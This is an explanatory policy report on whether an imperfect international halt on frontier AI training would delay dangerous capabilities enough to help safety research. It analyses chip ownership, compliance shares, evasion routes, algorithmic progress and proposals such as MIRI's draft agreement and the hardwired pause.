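# Does a leaky halt on frontier AI training still buy useful time for safety?

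## What a leaky halt is, and the two arguments about it

A frontier training halt is a rule or agreement that stops developers from training AI models above a set limit on capability or computing power. Frontier models are the most capable at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. Developers build a model by training it, which means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numerical settings, called weights. A training halt does not restrict inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, so people could keep using existing models.

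Advocates of a halt expect AI systems to become dangerous before anyone knows how to make them safe, whether through misuse, conflict between states, or developers losing control of them. But any halt would leak, because some states would stay outside it, some developers would cheat, and some work would continue legally below the training limit. The question is how much a leaky halt would delay dangerous capabilities, and whether safety researchers could make use of the delay.

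### Why most proposals limit compute

Regulators might prefer to limit capability directly, but they can count chips more easily, because nobody can predict exactly how capable a model will be before it is trained. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models and to do AI research. Developers measure the compute in a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that checking a compute limit is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them.

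A cap on the size of a single training job restricts frontier training but leaves most everyday use of AI untouched, because training concentrates chips. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips in one data centre to train Astra. That is an outsider's estimate, but only the order of magnitude matters here. One copy of a finished model runs on a small group of chips. Serving millions of users also takes an enormous fleet, but the fleet does many small, separate jobs that its owner can spread over many sites.

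*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training, which is the further, usually cheaper, training a model gets after the main run. If a dangerous model already exists, a cap on new training does little about it, and authorities have to control who runs it and for what. The same goes for automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI systems, because much of that work is inference. The level of capability at which a halt begins therefore matters a good deal, since the closer compliant developers are to dangerous capability when they stop, the less progress a cheater has to make to reach it.

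### Three ways a halt leaks

Leakage is frontier-relevant AI development that continues during a halt. It comes from three places:

- **States that do not join.** The United States stops, and a Chinese company openly trains its next model.
- **Covert programmes**, which are training efforts hidden from the parties. An operator registers a data centre for inference and quietly trains a model on part of it.
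- **Work below the limit.** A laboratory trains a model of the permitted size with better methods, and the result matches last year's larger one.

In most discussions, states outside the halt put the tightest limit on how much time it buys. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. These are rough judgements from late 2025, and they exclude the time it would then take to get from that frontier to dangerous capability.

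Three of the Berkeley academics who proposed a "hardwired pause" concede in Mint that inspectors may never detect someone training a small model on a single computer. But to go significantly beyond Astra, they write, an evader would have to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while persuading the world that the chips were doing something else.

Laboratories can keep advancing AI without deception by training within the limit and relying on algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that lower the compute needed to reach a given capability. The compliant share, a common measure of how complete a halt is, does not capture this progress. It is the fraction of the world's AI compute whose owners observe the halt, and a laboratory that trains at exactly the permitted size counts as fully compliant. A halt could therefore leak even with a compliant share of 100 per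 cent.

### Delay, and time that safety work can use

Delay is how much later a given capability first appears anywhere in the world because of the halt:

*delay = earliest arrival anywhere with the halt − earliest arrival anywhere without it*

An invented case shows why the word "anywhere" matters. Suppose that without a halt the leading laboratory would reach some dangerous capability in month 12 and a rival would reach it in month 18. Now suppose a five-year halt binds the leader but not the rival. If the rival keeps its old pace, the halt delays the capability's first arrival by six months, even though the leader is bound for five years. If the rival had been relying on the leader's work and slips to month 24, the delay is twelve months.

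The lead is how many months ago the front-runner reached the follower's current capability. Diffusion is what the follower gains from the front-runner's advances through publication, copying, theft or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A halt reduces diffusion because a front-runner that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. Catch-up time, the time a follower needs to reach a front-runner that has stopped, can therefore be longer than the lead.

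The useful time for safety work can be shorter or longer than the delay itself. In the example, the leader's researchers may spend twelve months learning how to keep such a system under control, but that year helps very little if the rival builds the system first and ignores their findings. If halted laboratories move staff and chips from capability work to safety work, however, a year of delay may produce more safety research than an ordinary year.

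### The case for a porous halt

Supporters of an imperfect halt need not show that nothing would leak. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Progress at the frontier needs very large inputs of chips, electricity and money.
2. A small number of companies, states and suppliers hold those inputs.
3. Governments can bind that small number.
4. Development that escapes the halt moves more slowly than the frontier would otherwise have moved.
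5. Safety researchers can put the time gained to use.

The claim about large inputs has the strongest numerical support. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites modelling by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run of frontier models has grown about 3.5 times per year since 2020. On that trend, the largest single runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. However, these figures are for developers who reach a capability first. Algorithmic progress lowers the cost for those who follow, and a leak during a halt consists largely of developers matching capabilities that others have already reached.

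Few actors hold the inputs, and this is clearest in chipmaking, where a handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), tracking new chips at the factory looks considerably easier than finding those already sold.

Whether governments can bind the few frontier developers depends on inspection and incentives. The AI Frontiers article *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues optimistically that inspectors with access to records, hardware and staff could make a large unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. On incentives, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that laboratory leaders increasingly saw a need to slow down, but that none was in a position to do so alone. A common rule addresses that problem among the companies it covers, but it does not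 restrain companies or countries outside it.

Leaked programmes would progress more slowly because they have less compute and less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, uses the second mechanism to argue for American regulation even without a treaty, since weaker American models would also slow Chinese progress. The effect of the first depends on research elasticity, which is how strongly research speed responds to compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so a programme with a hundredth of the compute works at a tenth of the speed. At an elasticity of 1, it works at a hundredth of the speed. A supporter and a critic of a halt who agree on how many chips have escaped can therefore still differ tenfold on how fast the leaked programmes work.

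Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that extra time could be useful now. He thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models are strong enough for that, and he believes that "an extra year or two" before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He does not estimate how much safety a year would add.

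### The objection

Opponents can accept that a halt would slow the frontier and still think it a mistake. They expect, first, that the lead would pass to more secretive or less careful developers, because those are disproportionately the ones who would keep training. This casts doubt on the premise that safety researchers can use the time, since their results have to reach whoever builds the dangerous system. It also casts doubt on the premise that governments can bind the few, because the more completely others stop, the more a state gains by staying out.

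Opponents also expect outsiders to lose sight of progress. Much of what the public and governments know about AI capability comes from companies that release models and let others test them. Developers who breach a halt would have strong reasons to release nothing. A government cannot enforce a rule against violations it cannot see, so this objection also counts against the premise about binding. The secrecy would also leave the parties without evidence to test the premise that leaked work moves slowly, when they most need it.

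The remaining worry is that capabilities will jump when the halt ends. Overhang is capability that developers could gain quickly at that point because compute, methods or money built up during the halt. If they recover most of the lost ground within months, much of the delay disappears. Safety researchers also miss the intermediate models on which they would have tested their methods. This worry again challenges the premise that the time is usable, although a supporter can reply that the size of the jump depends on what the halt allows people to stockpile.

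A halt cannot suffer both problems at full strength, because they are worst at different levels of leakage. A shift of the lead is most serious when leakage is heavy and a rival comes close to full speed, while a jump is most serious when leakage is light, since only then does the halt hold back much capability to be released later. A critic can still fairly say that a halt goes wrong in one way or the other, and a halt with moderate leakage may suffer some of both.

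### The proposals that made the question practical

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, is about four times over the upper limit. Nobody could hold more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, an amount that cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts some research, because better algorithms would let permitted runs produce more capable models. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, and they expect the halt to last as long as the safety problem does, potentially decades.

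Employees of the leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave the number as 1,324. Amodei signed it. The signers wrote, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask for a halt.

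AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* the same month and presents its "Plan A" scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives only in 2040. The deal makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier and then advance slowly together. Much of the design addresses the worry about lost visibility. The plan also deliberately gives up the lead that most American proposals try to protect.

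Amodei's September essay proposes slowing down in steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators access like that of employees, then companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He says that pacing does not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, adds principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. In it he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. This is the argument about the lead, and he makes it even though he thinks extra time would be very valuable.

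More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed the hardwired pause in a working paper of early October 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, some with an approved model built into the circuits. Existing training chips would gradually leave service so that nobody could use them to restart the race. The proposal is in effect a halt designed around the overhang problem. The researchers think it could last ten years or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient, and they admit that it needs a thorough census of the chips already in circulation. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has paused. Fithian told Nautilus that if one of the two refused, the others could still slow it down "a lot".

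### Where Washington and Beijing stand

That assumption is some way from current policy. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced this on television, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has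 explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both want reasonable AI rules for safety, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. But in Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". None of the steps the two governments announced that autumn limits model training. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

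Washington meanwhile tightened its chip controls in November to cover Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. If that is right and China stayed outside a halt, other governments could cut off a substantial part of its compute because it would be located in their countries. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.

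## How few organizations and suppliers frontier training depends on

The claim that few organizations control the inputs to frontier training covers three groups: the developers who train the best models, the companies that own the chips, and the suppliers that make the chips. A government can control one group without controlling the others, so it matters which groups a halt relies on.

### Who uses the chips and who owns them

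Five American developers have the most compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

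The table includes every chip a developer uses for research, training or inference, whoever owns it. H100-equivalents are based on the peak speed listed on each chip's specification sheet, so they don't account for memory and software, which also affect real performance.

Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted that into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending was similar, at 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors how much capacity Anthropic had. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that, for DeepMind and Meta, Epoch had to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI, advertising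 and cloud customers.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of them were running, if new chips take three months to install. In that case the five used a little under 40 per cent of the world's working AI compute. If installation takes six months, they used about half.

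Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from these companies and a few others.

Compute can move between users quickly. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX also agreed to rent Google 110,000 chips from October. A halt that applied only to the five laboratories would leave roughly half or more of the world's AI compute unrestricted, and the cloud companies could rent the laboratories' share to somebody else.

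The largest sites hold a large part of the total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the two Colossus sites together reached about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had about 470,000 at the end of 2025 and added around 200,000 in the next six months. Outsiders can follow construction at this scale from satellite images, as Epoch does at Colossus 2.

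A single training run needs far less than these totals. In one of the largest known runs of 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, about a thousandth of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Frontier developers need many more chips because they also run experiments, which used more of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 than its final training runs did. A laboratory that only wants to match an older model can skip many of those experiments.

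### Who makes the chips, and who knows how to use them

Manufacturing is the most concentrated part of the supply chain. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, has built the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) names Nvidia and Huawei among the few companies that can design AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the few that can make them. A similarly small group supplies high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

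China is weak at several of these points. The Dutch and American governments have kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and the United States has banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that covers AI risk, reports that only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory. It also puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. That figure presumably includes chips that American companies design and Taiwanese factories make, so the American lead would also depend on Taiwan.

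Few people can advance the frontier either, though their number is harder to measure. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI calls it relatively small but gives no figure. He expects a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. Automated AI research would remove this obstacle, and OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on AI systems. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that their use of coding agents, valued at outside customers' prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026.

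### What the ratio between America and China counts

The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. This ratio compares countries, not laboratories, and it varies considerably depending on what one includes.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips that Chinese companies own and finds just over 5 per cent of the world total, a share that has fallen over time. The five big American owners hold about 14 times as much. Epoch leaves out smuggled chips and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to include both in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

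| Source of China's compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

This is about 14 per cent of the 20 million sold, so the rest of the world had about six times as much. The 90 per cent range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analysis reached nearly the same median by estimating what Chinese models need for training and daily use.

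If every country except China joined a halt, the compliant share would be about 95 per cent on Epoch's figures and about 86 per cent on ChinaTalk's. ChinaTalk's figure would rise to about 91 per cent if the countries that host the rented chips cut off Chinese customers. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But a laboratory can avoid that delay by training a model entirely abroad. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

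Epoch AI's estimates of individual developers' compute use do not yet cover any Chinese laboratory, which makes it harder to compare American and Chinese laboratories directly. The gap is still clearly wide. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. OpenAI alone had more than half as much compute as ChinaTalk attributes to all of China.

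### How many chips inspectors could find

AI 2040 estimates that the United States and China could together find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that most chips sit in data centres that draw as much electricity as a power station can supply, and that inspectors could trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

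The number is the share of chips that two cooperating governments might find after agreeing to a deal, so it is much higher than the share anyone could locate today. It applies to each country's own stock, and the United States would use it to judge how many chips China might have kept back. It does not measure compliance, since a government can know where a chip is and still be unable to stop its owner from training on it.

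ChinaTalk's median estimate is that a quarter of the AI compute physically inside China was smuggled in. Smuggled chips leave few formal records, so sales records would probably not be enough to find all the chips. Inspectors would have to find the smuggled ones by looking for large sites or with the help of the Chinese authorities. If Beijing wanted to hide chips, these would be the obvious choice. By 2029, when the scenario's deal begins, smuggled chips would be a much smaller share of the total, unless smuggling had grown as fast as legal sales.

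Even if the estimate is right, the remainder, 1.5% of the compute now inside China, is about 27,000 H100-equivalents, more than Meta used for Llama 3 405B. This does not establish that an operator could bring that many hidden chips together and run them undetected.

### How many developers are close to the frontier

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests into a single capabilities index. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has stayed between four and 14 months.

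Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear closer on some measures. Epoch AI first estimated that they lag closed models by three months on average, and its later analysis, *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, raised the estimate to four. That analysis counts an open model as caught up if there is at least a 5 per cent chance that it is better than the closed one. When Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. In October 2026 the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months, and the best open model was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). All these lags are measured between public releases, so they leave out any stronger model that a laboratory has not released.

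Other measures make the race look closer. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at a record low of 6 per cent in July 2026, down from between 10 and 15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. But a gap in test scores does not convert directly into a lead in months.

Applying these lags to the main developers gives a rough tally. Where to place the American companies is a matter of judgement, since in May 2026 Epoch AI described DeepMind as behind the top two in coding agents and Meta as spending heavily to catch up.

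| Distance from the frontier | Developers probably within it | Governments a halt would need |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | United States |
| 6 months | Also Meta and SpaceXAI, and at times the best Chinese developer | United States, and at times China |
| 12 months | Also Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba | United States and China |

The American government could halt training at the top tier of developers by restricting two or three companies. Halting it at every company within a year of the frontier would mean restricting about nine, four of which are under the Chinese government's authority. That is still few enough for the two governments to manage.

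Open weights weaken this control because a halt cannot recall a model that its developer has already published. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Most of their makers probably could not train a model of that size from scratch, but they can modify one, and a cap on large training runs would not stop them.

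### Which kind of concentration a porous halt needs

Concentration among developers only helps a government decide whom to stop first. If the leaders stop while their chips stay on the market, the next developer can rent them, and the assumption that leaked work moves slowly fails. Supporters of a leaky halt therefore rely mainly on concentrated ownership of chips, because a rule on Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would reach most of the world's AI compute, whoever rents it.

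Who owns the existing chips at the start of a halt soon matters less than the production of new ones. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in the first year of a halt, two-thirds of all AI compute at the end of that year would be in chips sold since the halt began. Governments would have to track those chips from the factory. Controlling the cloud companies could be enough for a halt of a few months, but a halt of several years would also require control over chipmaking.

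### How long the concentration could last

Algorithmic progress keeps increasing the number of companies that can match a past frontier model. The industry research firm SemiAnalysis found that the time open models took to match the first closed model of a generation halved with each new generation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. That finding is about running models, so it does not show that hobbyists can train frontier models.

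The big five's share of AI compute rose by eight percentage points in under two years, but the total grew so fast that the compute owned by everyone else more than doubled. An inspector looking for hidden chips has to worry about the absolute number of chips outside the big five. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's smaller customers led its growth. Companies in China bought more than a million gaming and design cards from Nvidia this year to use for AI, because those cards fall just under the American export limits.

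Governments can still influence where chips go. After the US threatened to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours also expects American chips to still provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of next year.

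Chipmaking looks the most durable of the three. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee that China is trying to bring nearly every major part of the chip supply chain inside its borders, and Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China. But Huawei gained that lead partly because official Nvidia exports paused, and it still depends on foreign or stockpiled memory. Barnett points out that new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature, and he thinks a way to make AI chips without huge factories is unlikely to appear soon.

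In *The Closing Window* Barnett rates how reversible each loss of control would be:

| Rating | Developments that would weaken governments' control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Operators defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspection; nobody punishes violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics shift |
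| Almost impossible to reverse | Methods improve; a far more efficient kind of AI appears; someone builds or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one that can run and copy itself without human help |

Governments can repair policy failures, but they cannot make researchers forget a discovery, and Barnett says nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Losing track of chips falls between these cases. Barnett's table lists it as difficult to reverse, but he also writes that it might be "effectively irreversible" if chips spread widely enough. He thinks states could more easily recover chips concentrated in hidden facilities, given enough political will.

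Several of the routes he describes involve governments rather than private smugglers. A government that expects a halt has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand, and one that already keeps chips at military sites may refuse to let inspectors in. He thinks that if states stopped trusting the monitoring equipment on their rivals' chips, each side might have to switch off its own chips and let the other check, which would end the ordinary use of AI that most halt proposals try to protect.

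Barnett sees no reliable way for governments to tell when chips have spread too far, so he wants them to act before deciding on any halt. He recommends tracking existing chips, selling chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspection later, and steering small buyers towards rented compute so that the chips stay in a few large data centres.

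## How much delay a given share of compliance produces

To turn a compliant share into a delay, one has to estimate how fast the remaining developers would work with the chips they still had. Suppose the owners of a share *c* of the world's AI compute observe a halt, and everyone who carries on pools the rest. Their research then runs at this fraction of the world's old pace:

*speed = (1 − c)^e*

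Here *e* is the research elasticity, which measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. The table is an illustration, not a forecast. Its last column gives the time the leakers would need to make the progress an unrestricted world would have made in one year.

| Compliant share | Speed at e = 0.3 | Speed at e = 0.5 | Speed at e = 1 | Time for a year's progress at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
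| 50% | 81% | 71% | 50% | 1.4 years |
| 90% | 50% | 32% | 10% | 3.2 years |
| 99% | 25% | 10% | 1% | 10 years |
| 99.9% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% | 32 years |

The last few percentage points of compliance matter most. If half the world's compute complies, a year's progress takes about 17 months, a delay of only five months. Raising compliance from 90 to 99 per cent adds almost seven years of delay, because it cuts the remaining compute tenfold.

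Uncertainty about how many chips China has makes a large difference to the estimated delay. If every other country joined a halt and the elasticity were 0.5, what would normally be a year's progress would take about 4.5 years on Epoch AI's count of China's chips, which implies 95 per cent compliance, and about 2.7 years on ChinaTalk's, which implies 86 per cent.

### What the formula leaves out

Leakers who cannot pool their chips are slower still. If ten equal programmes split the last 1 per cent of compute and keep their work secret from one another, each has 0.1 per cent and works at 3 per cent of the old speed, compared with 10 per cent if they pooled their chips. The delay depends on whichever programme finishes first, so keeping leakers apart lengthens it considerably.

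The formula also overstates the delay by making a second simplification, which is to treat the world before the halt as one pool of compute. OpenAI had about a tenth of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A leaked pool with 1 per cent of the world's compute would therefore have a tenth of OpenAI's, and would work at 32 per cent of its speed. The leakers would take about three years to make a year's progress, instead of the ten the formula gives. The true figure is probably in between, since OpenAI's pace depended partly on everyone else's work. The formula also ignores diffusion, the progress leakers make by copying a front-runner.

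*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) applies the same rule but lets compute grow. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and better models make research ten times as productive by the end. Gan assumes an elasticity of 0.5.

Under Gan's equation, a programme with 1 per cent of the compute needs about 51 months if its chips also double every six months, and about 26 years if its stock never grows. Whether leakers can get new chips therefore matters at least as much as how many they start with.

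### A programme that waits for better methods

A developer with good researchers may still lack the compute for the final training run. Suppose a programme has a fixed stock of compute, because it is hidden or stays below a legal limit. It can train at 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement, but the capability it wants needs 10^26. It can wait for algorithmic progress to cut the requirement a hundredfold. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the wait is log 100 / log *r* years.

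| Fall in compute needed per year | Wait if the rate holds | Wait if research inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 16 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

The last column allows for the likelihood that progress itself would slow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that frontier companies have been roughly tripling both their staff and their experimental compute every year. They use a standard economic model of research in which each discovery tends to make the next one harder, so developers need ever more inputs just to keep improving at a constant rate. If inputs freeze, improvement continues but slows every year. With *T* as the wait at a constant rate, the longer wait is:

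*(3^(e × T) − 1) / (e × ln 3)*

The table uses an elasticity of 0.5. The slowdown delays a programme most when progress is already slow, because a programme that needs only a year or two finishes before the effect builds up.

A hidden programme with a hundredth of the world's research inputs would take ten times as long as the last column shows if it had to discover every improvement itself. But if permitted research continued almost as before and researchers published it, the programme could use the results, and the middle column would be more accurate.

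### How fast methods improve

The table's lowest rate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. They looked mainly at pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of general data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It fits a line through the models that used the least training compute for their level of capability, and finds that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

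Estimates differ partly because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so researchers often fit these lines through a handful of models. According to Epoch AI, published estimates for pre-training run from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including their error ranges, and the line-fitting method has occasionally produced absurd results such as 30,000 times a year. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates progress.

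The studies also measure different things. MIRI's figure is for developers catching up, who can train on the outputs of stronger models. DistilBERT, an early model made this way, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the original's training compute. A developer trying to surpass every existing model has no stronger model to learn from. The highest rates are therefore a better guide to how soon a developer evading the halt could match today's frontier than to how soon it could surpass it.

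Developers who cannot scale up may progress more slowly than any of these figures suggest, because some methods save more compute the larger the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, nearly all of it from two changes in method.

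That extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiment, so it is not very reliable. Cunningham and colleagues cite related work that estimates pre-training progress at 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. At 1.5 times a year, the wait for a hundredfold gain would last 11 years.

Better training data would shorten the delay, because a halt that limited chips would do little to stop people from preparing data. Epoch AI suspects that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from cleaner, better-targeted and synthetic data. It notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks data explains this better than new algorithms do.

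### Whether new methods need large experiments

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training methods that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 adopted, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine of the 36 were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, and testing them took almost no computation but many chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

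His count includes only experiments that reached a published paper. Failed attempts and later tests at full scale would add to the compute needed, possibly by a lot. The count also gives a minor speed-up the same weight as a breakthrough. A University of Chicago team considered the size of the advances and reached a more restrictive conclusion in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. It found that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers could not simply scale them up from small versions. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) adds that other advances do not depend on compute, and that researchers could use them to keep improving models even if the world's total compute froze.

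The transformer shows how both findings can hold. On Barnett's figures, its inventors used one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. A small laboratory could therefore have made the discovery, but the method's full advantage appears only in very large runs. AI researchers interviewed by Forethought, a research group, for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* likewise said that some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale, and that it is unclear how far many small experiments can replace a few big ones. A halt would probably slow the use of new methods more than their discovery, and developers evading it would often not know which of their discoveries were worth using.

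Barnett also found that the compute used to develop each new method was growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, a typical method in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, which is MIRI's upper limit for a whole training run. A halt at that level might then slow research noticeably. But researchers have used more compute partly because they had more, and Barnett expects that under a cap they would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

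### What a fixed limit permits as methods improve

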